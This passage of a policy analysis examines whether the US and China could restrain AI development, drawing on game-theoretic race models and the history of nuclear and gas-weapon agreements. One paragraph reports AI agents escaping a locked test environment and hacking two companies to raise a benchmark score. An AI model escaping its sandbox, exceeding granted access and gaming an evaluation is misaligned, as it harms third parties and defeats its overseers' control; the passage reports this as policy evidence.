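If B holds back, A does best by holding back. If B races, A loses 30 by holding back and 26 by racing, so it races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is always the better choice. With these numbers, A should hold back if it sees at least a 29% chance that B will. If the loss from being left behind is 30 instead of 10, A needs to be at least 71% sure.

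American officials have used this argument in public. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The centre, a left-leaning Washington think tank that wants the two countries to discuss slowing down, points out that Washington might reconsider if China showed it was willing to pause, or might find another reason to go on. Bessent's words fit a stag hunt, but someone who simply wanted to win would also have good reason to say them.

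According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a conditional pause in mind. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, provided that this could be effectively verified, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

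A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model therefore includes both fear of disaster and fear of the rival, and *e* measures the latter.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

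- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to the same maximum.

The first result is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and the team wins with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

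Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In these examples, the danger is greater when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or a smaller μ. When μ is small, differences in skill matter less, so a team can gain more by dropping precautions.

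Surprisingly, the teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team's capability is public, the leader gambles whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. Public knowledge is therefore at least as dangerous as private knowledge when enmity is high, but it can be safer when enmity is low and μ is small, as the last row shows.

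Armstrong and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, so it can't show whether states would keep one. It does show that rivals who agree completely about the danger may still take terrible risks. It also suggests that monitoring could add to the danger if the race continued, because two rivals who learned they were nearly level might both cut corners on safety. But rivals can't really avoid knowing how they compare, since AI companies publish their models' test scores.

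*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders who hear nothing about a rival's testing and safeguards will assume that it has abandoned safety in a reckless race. In the stag hunt above, that assumption is enough to start such a race.

### The Baruch Plan: great fear and no agreement

In the history of nuclear weapons, fear produced no agreement in one case and a partial agreement in another. The first case began in June 1946, ten months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and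 would have wide powers of inspection. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states instead ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked the plan, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

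The episode is weak evidence about fear of a shared danger, because although both governments spoke of a threat to humanity, each was mainly worried about the other. In 1946 Moscow feared a weapon that only Washington had, and Stalin thought a Soviet bomb would reduce that danger. In terms of the threshold, q was close to zero or even negative, and G was the end of the American monopoly. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing what Stalin was building. It is also doubtful how serious either government was, since the Soviet bomb programme was already under way and the United States tested two more bombs that July.

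### The 1963 test ban: an agreement as wide as the fear

Fallout was a much better example of a shared danger, because some of it came down on the people whose government had set off the bomb. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that collects in bone. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961, and governments carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. That October the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both came out of it wanting an agreement.

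Washington and Moscow tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. A visit to the site might settle the question, but it was also an opportunity to spy. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and Washington asked for seven. Daley reads both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, since no expert had derived either from the science. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley writes that the effect was real, but its usefulness to a state that wanted to cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

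In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. None of the three has tested a nuclear weapon above ground since. But both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

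The threshold explains this pattern fairly well. An atmospheric test was almost certain to do some harm through fallout, and the superpowers lost little by giving up such tests because they could test underground instead. Underground tests were still militarily useful but produced little fallout, so the main shared fear didn't apply to them. France and China, which had much more to learn from testing, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

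Fear doesn't fully explain the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, though. A state could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Washington and Moscow also hoped the treaty would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have made both leaders keener to sign an agreement, but it didn't close the gap between the three yearly inspections Moscow would accept for a full test ban and the seven Washington wanted.

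### What Washington and Beijing fear in 2026

The two governments now use some of the same language about AI. Four months before Shenzhen, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control (Center for American Progress). According to China's summary of Xi's September talks with Trump, the two sides can work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules but said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

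When officials are more specific, the danger they describe is often the other side's AI. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. China's state broadcaster attacked Anthropic in a late-summer post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms for talks. The post called for a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and for the United States to prove first that any rules would bind its own companies. As in 1946, the state that is behind wants the leader to go first.

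The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party fears an uncontrollable model from an American company under commercial pressure more than one from a Chinese laboratory. This is a guess about private beliefs. If it is right, Beijing might think the world is in danger but see little risk in its own programme, and the threshold calculation counts only the danger a state would add itself. The phrase "loss of control" also has several meanings in Chinese discussions, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the centre cites, so similar wording may refer to different fears.

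Governments' actions at home are better evidence, because they require giving something up. The Trump administration has built what the centre calls a secret, de facto licensing system for advanced models. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. But in September it also reached an accord with the AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." China requires companies to register and test models. Sheehan describes its rules as the most extensive in the world, though the early ones were mainly meant to control what AI put online.

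Sheehan proposes to build on this with what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake, whatever the other does, and the two exchange methods for testing models. That would work where a precaution benefits a country even if its rival doesn't take it, but it can't produce restraint that is worthwhile only if the rival joins in.

The clearest shared fear may be of third parties. In August Bessent previewed an agenda for the talks that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Two rivals can cooperate on such guardrails without either slowing its own AI development. Both governments' domestic rules suggest that they see some danger in AI, but neither has shown that it cares more about that danger than about what it hopes to gain by leading.

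### The calls to slow down

The people who build the technology have expressed more fear of it. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does the research for its own successors. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the means to do so in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

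Amodei went further in a September essay that called for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the plan in three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. It also adds principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible.

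The plan reflects both kinds of fear, and the two conflict. Asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its AI industry invites suspicion, and Beijing answered the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which a rival sees one country's defensive steps as aggression and responds in kind.

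For public knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues derived the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, where *s* is the leader's level of safety, Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. A longer lead lets the leader take more care, which supports the case for the export controls, but more enmity makes it take less, which supports their critics. If the controls widened the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, safety would stay at 0.5. Nobody has measured either quantity for the real race, so the formula can't settle the dispute.

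Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had welcomed the September essay. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics outside Trump's circle are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but observes that Anthropic is winning it, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. A company that would profit from a rule can still be right about the risk, but its warning is less persuasive, and a government that starts with a low estimate of the danger has an easy reason not to raise it.

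### Would a visible accident help?

Some advocates expect events to persuade people whom warnings have not. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, long an advocate of fast development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter appeared a week after the disclosure. Unlike a forecast, an accident can give two governments with different estimates of q the same evidence.

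The response was more modest. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed a similar incident that month, both paused training on new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Bessent ruled out a pause seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Later in September, the White House announced the channel for reporting AI incidents, which imposes no limits.

An accident could also speed up the race, because it shows how powerful the technology is. Agents that break into companies on their own are alarming, but they also show what a state could do with them. Suppose an incident raises a government's estimate of q from 0.02 to 0.06 and its estimate of G from 10 to 15. With D still at 200, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.075. The government would still cheat, because q has tripled but remains below the threshold. The Cuban missile crisis both encouraged agreement and sped up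 the race. It helped bring about the test ban, but the Soviet Union also built long-range missiles rapidly in the years that followed. Many historians think it did so partly to avoid ever having to back down from a position of weakness again.

Much would depend on whom each government blamed. If Beijing concluded from the Hugging Face attack that American companies are careless, it might raise its estimate of the danger from American AI but not from Chinese AI. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks that showing China honestly what happened would be a powerful way to influence it. The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions. Such a briefing might persuade Chinese officials that their own models could do the same. They would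 also learn how capable OpenAI's internal systems were, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can make a close race between hostile rivals more dangerous.

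## How does reciprocity keep rivals to a bargain?

A government may keep an agreement out of reciprocity, because it expects the other side to answer a breach in kind. This can restrain even a government that doesn't fear the technology enough to keep the agreement, either because it thinks the technology is fairly safe or because it thinks a lead is worth almost any risk. Under an AI agreement, the obvious way to retaliate would be to resume the forbidden training. That threat works only if the government tempted to cheat cares enough about the future and the other side would notice a breach while it could still respond.

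### What the future is worth

Suppose that the two states in the prisoner's dilemma play a round every year, with no known last year. (If they knew which year was the last, both would advance in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back the year before either, and the bargain would unravel all the way to the start.)

The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

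Suppose each state holds back until the other advances, and from then on advances for ever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. If A keeps the bargain, it gets R = 3 every year, which is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

If A cheats, it gets T = 5 this year and P = 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

In general, A keeps the bargain if R/(1 − *d*) is at least T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives R ≥ T − *d*(T − P), and rearranging gives

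*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A government with *d* = 0.9 would get 30 from honesty and 14 from cheating, so it keeps its word. A government with *d* = 0.4 would get 5 from honesty and about 5.7 from cheating, so it cheats. The threat behind the bargain is believable because once B is advancing, A also does better by advancing.

So far we have assumed that the rival reacts after one year. If it takes L years, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the same steps show that the bargain holds if *d*<sup>L</sup> ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.9, the bargain survives a delay of six years (0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53) but not seven (0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.48). The next table also covers a temptation of 9 instead of 5, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

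| Discount factor | Longest delay the bargain survives if T = 5 | If T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 1 year | Fails at any delay |
| 0.4 | Fails at any delay | Fails at any delay |

Strong evidence of the Soviet germ weapons programme emerged only about fourteen years after the convention took effect. On these numbers, a delay that long would stop reciprocity from working even between patient governments. The United States could also do little to deter a breach by threatening to take up germ weapons again, because it had already given them up regardless of what Moscow did.

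### How much punishment a bargain needs

Permanent retaliation, known as the grim strategy, is a dangerous way to enforce a bargain because one mistake ends cooperation for good. If there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly believes the other has cheated, the bargain has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. A shorter punishment does less damage when it is a mistake, but it also deters cheating less.

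In the game above, a state that cheats for one year gains 2, then loses 2, discounted, in each later year of punishment. At *d* = 0.9, it loses only 1.8 from one year of punishment, so deterring it takes two years, over which it loses 3.4. If T is 9, cheating gains 6 and the punishment has to last four years. If T is 22, cheating gains 19, which is more than the 18 a state would lose even under permanent punishment.

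Downs and colleagues made a similar calculation for their tariff model. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff when they have no agreement, and both would gain by cutting it together. They can agree on a cut of any size, and *d* is 0.95. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from secretly keeping one's own tariff high rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Enforcing a 5% cut takes a threat of two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of 37.19% even permanent punishment is not enough. That figure comes from assumed payoffs, not real trade talks, but the pattern holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. By this reasoning, the United States and China would need hardly any threat of punishment to maintain a channel for reporting AI incidents, but a severe one to enforce a ban on training large models.

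Downs and colleagues point out that the punishment must harm the cheat at least as much as cheating benefited it. The punishment needed may be larger or smaller than the harm to the victim. A victim that answers a small secret advantage with an equally small one of its own may therefore be doing too little.

A state that retaliates also hurts itself, because its payoff falls from 3 a year to 1. It may therefore hesitate, and a rival that expects it to hesitate has less to fear. A government that is very frightened of AI has a further reason to hesitate, since answering a breach by racing adds to the danger that made it want the agreement. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state whose rival races loses 26 by racing and 30 by holding back, so its threat to race is believable. If its own racing raised the chance of disaster enough, it would lose more by racing than by holding back, and the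 threat would no longer be believable. Fear of the technology and reciprocity can therefore work against each other.

### What warring states did to each other

The laws of war are a hard test of reciprocity, because states that are already fighting have no higher authority to appeal to. The political scientist James Morrow studied how well states kept those laws in wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) reports his main findings. His draft book chapters for a New York University seminar, posted as *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (Institute for International Law and Justice, 2009), give fuller figures.

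Morrow split each war into pairs of states that had fought each other. He and his assistants read histories of the wars and graded each side's conduct toward the other on nine issues, including gas and germ weapons, prisoners, civilians and aerial bombing. The grades reflected how bad the violations were and how often they happened. Of the 947 grades based on evidence, 41% were full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

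The two sides tended to behave alike. In 580 of 1,066 comparisons they had the same grade, and in all but 76 they were within one grade of each other. (Each pair is counted twice, once from each side.) Matching grades don't prove reciprocity, since a brutal war may worsen both armies' conduct. Morrow therefore controlled for the issue, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and other influences. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, a fall in one side's conduct from full compliance to none went with a fall of about one grade in the other's, which is a large effect but much smaller than if each side had fully matched the other.

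Joint ratification made these responses 28% to 162% stronger than in the other cases. Morrow argues that when both sides have ratified, each knows what the other has accepted, and so which acts will bring a response. But the finding depends on his adjustments. In a simpler comparison in the IILJ draft, the average gap between the two sides' grades was the same when both had ratified as when neither had, and wider when only one had.

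Ratification also mattered more for democracies than for other governments. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than those that hadn't, even apart from what the enemy did, and those that hadn't ratified had the worst record of all. About a third of the gap between the two groups came from bombing, which no treaty regulated and democracies did on a huge scale. For other governments, ratification made little difference beyond the added deterrence when the enemy had ratified too. If this carries over to AI, a Chinese signature alone would be weak evidence that Beijing would comply, and an American signature would be stronger evidence that Washington would. A survey experiment by the legal scholar Adam Chilton gives qualified support to the view that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity (Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*).

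States responded quickly to violations. After one side's first violation, the other had a more than 40% chance of committing its own the next day, and about a five-in-six chance within five days. First violations also tended to come early in a war. The daily risk of one fell by more than half in the first month, presumably because states that saw an advantage in breaking a rule did so at once.

The study can't show directly that one act caused another. Morrow had no complete record of violations for any war, so he graded conduct over each whole war and dated only the first breach. Where both sides behaved well, he couldn't tell whether they feared retaliation or would have held back anyway. Chilton, reviewing the later book in *Gaming the Laws of War*, finds it hard to follow how Morrow tested some of his claims. He adds that nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties, so we can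 no longer learn much about a state from its ratification.

The book's clearest example is Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million men. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners of war, while the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi leadership also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to clear much of their land for German settlers, so the Soviet Union's failure to ratify can't account for the whole difference.

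The ranking of issues is more useful for AI. States complied best with the rules on gas and germ weapons, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, worst, civilians. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or a man who is trying to surrender. When individuals can break a rule without orders, the enemy can't easily tell whether the government is still trying to keep it. The enemy may then retaliate against a government that meant to comply, and the rule collapses.

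An AI agreement would fall between these extremes. A cap on very large training runs resembles the gas ban, since only a few organisations could break it. But most of those organisations are companies, and a company might exceed the cap without its government's knowledge. The other government would then have to decide whether the company had acted alone or with official approval. In Morrow's data, states responded at least as strongly to violations by individuals as to official ones. He suggests this may be sensible, because retaliation can push a government to discipline its own people but is less likely to change the behaviour of a government that has already decided to cheat.

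Retaliation also deters only if the victim is able to retaliate. Morrow examined seventeen cases in which one side began serious violations early in a war although his model predicted that it wouldn't. In at least eleven, he judged that the violator benefited overall even if the victim responded in kind. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond, and Germany bombed Soviet cities after destroying much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

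### Why the European enemies did not use gas on each other

Poison gas is the classic case of reciprocity in war. Both sides used it heavily on the Western Front in the First World War, although an 1899 declaration had banned shells made to spread it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol then banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. Nautilus Institute's *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* explains that states could ratify the protocol with reservations allowing them to use the banned weapons against states outside it and in retaliation. For states that made those reservations, the protocol was a promise not to use gas first.

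Britain and Germany repeated that promise to each other when war began in 1939. Both expected gas attacks and prepared for them, and British civilians carried masks. Yet neither used gas against the other's forces or cities in almost six years of war. (The restraint covered only enemies who could reply. The Nazi state murdered millions of captives with gas, most of them Jews.)

Italy and Japan used gas against countries that had none to use in return. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937 but was careful not to use it against American or British troops. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history of Allied gas policy, concludes that the Axis powers knew their stronger enemies had gas and were "presumably deterred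 by the risk of retaliation".

Allied leaders made the threat explicit. In May 1942, Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would use it on German cities. In June 1943, Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate fully if the Axis did. Deterrence also worked on the Allies. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold assessment of whether using gas would help Britain. They advised against it, partly because Germany would respond with gas. In *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, the historian Ulf Schmidt questions the credit given to Allied leaders for foresight and moral leadership in avoiding gas. Churchill's request supports Schmidt's view, as do British plans in 1940 to spray mustard gas on invading German troops, which would have broken the promise not to use it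 first.

Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald think fear of retaliation explains too little of why states hold back from using gas. They list wars in which a side with gas faced no threat of gas in return and still didn't use it, including the Korean War and the French war in Algeria (Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*). Their best example is the American war against Japan. Gas would have been very effective against soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where American troops used flamethrowers instead. They go too far in saying Japan couldn't have retaliated, since it had been using gas in China for years. But Japan could not have hit American cities, and by 1945 it could have done little to match an American gas campaign.

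They also ask why governments should fear gas more than other horrors. Both sides burned cities from the air and accepted retaliation for it, and gas is easier to defend against than most weapons, since a mask stops much of it. They answer that diplomats had set gas apart almost by accident. Delegates banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had made one, largely because the ban seemed unimportant. In the 1920s, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the weapon's power to win tariffs and budgets, and frightened the public into demanding a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a ban against the unanimous advice of the expert subcommittee. In each new ban, diplomats cited the last as proof that civilised nations had already condemned gas. By 1939, on this account, gas carried a stigma that had kept armies from treating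 it as an ordinary weapon.

The use of gas in Ethiopia and China doesn't settle the dispute, because both theories predict it. A state that fears retaliation will gas only enemies who can't retaliate, and one that thinks gas is unfit for wars between "civilised" nations may still gas people it doesn't consider civilised. Italian officials said that Ethiopia had not proved worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. War on the Rocks, an American security website, also reports that the norm against gas has protected civilians less well in non-Western countries.

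Jeffrey Legro offers a third explanation, based on how armies prefer to fight (*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, 1994). He compares gas with the bombing of cities, which both sides also avoided at first. In May 1940 British aircraft began bombing the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. Germany had said its restraint depended on British restraint, but it didn't reply in kind. Hitler reportedly blamed the raids on someone losing his head. On August 24, twelve German bombers hit London by mistake, killing four people. Churchill sent about a hundred bombers towards Berlin the next day, and restraint soon ended.

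Legro traces the difference to the two air forces. The Royal Air Force had believed since the First World War that bombing an enemy's homeland would win wars, and had been pressing for permission to try it. The German air force existed mainly to support the army. No such lobby pushed for gas in Britain. Officers remembered it as a nuisance from the last war, disliked the civilian chemists it involved, and gave it little money. None of the several wartime accidents with chemical weapons led to their use. In December 1943, for instance, German bombers hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas at Bari in Italy. The gas killed dozens of people, and the Allies covered it up.

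The German army and its chemists had fewer objections to gas. But Germany couldn't yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began, and its early victories and a growing shortage of raw materials made gas a low priority. Legro (2000) says fear of retaliation also had a significant influence, at least on the armed forces.

Fear of retaliation best explains why Germany and Britain didn't use gas even when one or the other was desperate, and why Italy and Japan used it against the enemies they did. It doesn't explain why states treated gas as a separate category of weapon in the first place, and Price and Tannenwald are persuasive on that point. Legro's cases also show that reciprocity depends on somebody deciding whether an incident was a breach, and officers who want to use a weapon will read the evidence differently from officers who don't. An AI laboratory or a military command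 that wanted to escape a limit would presumably be just as ready to see a breach in an ambiguous report from the other country.

Breaches of the gas ban were much easier to detect than breaches of most proposed AI agreements would be. The ban restricted use, and soldiers who have been gassed know it at once, so L, the time before a rival learns of a breach, was close to zero. A limit on AI training applies to work inside a building, and a rival might not learn of a breach for months or years.

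### Watching everyone else's record

Retaliating against a particular cheat is one form of reciprocity, which the political scientist Robert Keohane called specific reciprocity. In diffuse reciprocity, states cooperate because they expect others in general to do so over time. Parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 must obey them "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does, yet governments still justify their own conduct by pointing to the other side's. Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) uses Keohane's distinction to explain this. It argues that governments have formally given up specific reciprocity but still expect their restraint to bring them respect, legitimacy or restraint in return.

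Jeffrey Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* applies a similar idea to large treaties, where no member can watch every other. Kaplow argues that each state will comply as long as it thinks enough others are complying, which it judges by the treaty's record. Some states will tolerate a few cheats, while others will comply only if almost everyone else does. If several members are caught cheating, the least tolerant members may start cheating too, which makes the record worse and may lead others to follow. A good record can encourage more states to comply.

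He tested this on members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. He measured the record by the change in the number of members with secret weapons programmes over three years. The record hardly mattered for most members, since they did not want the bomb. For states already at high risk of seeking it, a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the probability of a weapons programme by about 25 percentage points.

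Kaplow checked in three ways whether states were reacting to dangerous neighbours regardless of the treaty. The result held when he allowed for rivals with weapons programmes, and again when he counted only violations outside a state's own region. It was also stronger for members than for states outside the treaty. These findings count against a simple chain of rivals copying each other. But only nine members had weapons programmes at any point in the period, so a few unusual countries could strongly influence the estimates. Many of the programmes were also secret, so other governments may not have known the record that Kaplow later reconstructed.

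When few members had accepted full inspections, the treaty's compliance record had no significant effect on what others did. Once about a quarter had accepted them, the effect could be large. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record reassures other members only if cheating would have been noticed. But inspection also makes a bad record more damaging.

A bargain between Washington and Beijing alone would have little record of this kind, because each would watch only one partner. Kaplow's argument applies more to a broad coalition like the one Scher and colleagues propose. In such a coalition, a middle-sized country that learned of several secret training projects might start its own, even if none threatened it directly.

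### A lead that ends the game

Reciprocity depends on states being able to retaliate later, and advanced AI might remove that chance. A state could secretly break the agreement and build systems that improve their own successors faster than any rival can follow. By the time a rival finds out, it may be unable to catch up, and its threat to resume its own training would no longer deter the state that cheated.

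To include this danger in the repeated game, let *p* be the chance that one year of cheating produces a permanent lead, after which the leader gets 5 every year. With probability 1 − *p*, the rival retaliates as before and each side gets 1 a year. At *d* = 0.9, cheating is worth 5 + 9(5*p* + 1 − *p*), or 14 + 36*p*, and honesty is still worth 30. Cheating is the better choice once *p* is above 16/36, or about 44%. If a permanent lead is worth 10 a year instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 20%.

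Patience usually helps sustain a bargain, but in the version where the lead is worth 5 a year, no discount factor is high enough to do so once *p* reaches 50%. The years after a breach are then worth 3 each on average, the same as honest years, and the cheating state has already gained its 5. The honest state could get 0 for ever, so it may break the agreement merely because it suspects the other will.

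The most common reply is that leads don't last. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945 and lost its monopoly four years later. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China in AI at only about six months. Ideas leak, engineers change jobs, and spies can steal a finished model far more easily than a bomb factory. If governments expect leads to fade, *p* is small and the ordinary repeated game applies again. But this reply relies on races in which people did the research. If AI systems came to do most of it, a six-month lead might grow, and nobody has seen such a race finish.

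Another reply is that the state that leads in AI might not use its advantage to shut its rival out. Price and Tannenwald observe that the United States had close to a nuclear monopoly for about ten years and didn't use the bomb in crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina. They attribute this partly to moral doubts, but also to a shortage of bombs and uncertainty about what the bombs would achieve. But Stalin didn't rely on American restraint and built his own bomb as fast as he could. A government that feared a rival's permanent lead in AI would probably race to catch up too.

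The ends of wars offer a rough test of how states behave when few rounds remain. If only the prospect of later rounds restrained them, losing states should start breaking rules as defeat approaches. IILJ's draft chapters list nine cases in which a side began serious violations after at least a year of war. The violator was clearly losing in only one of them, Serbia's forced march of some 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains in 1915. Germany had nerve gas in 1945 and lost without using it. This is mildly encouraging, but victors can still punish the leaders who lose a war, while no rival could punish a state that had won a permanent lead in AI.

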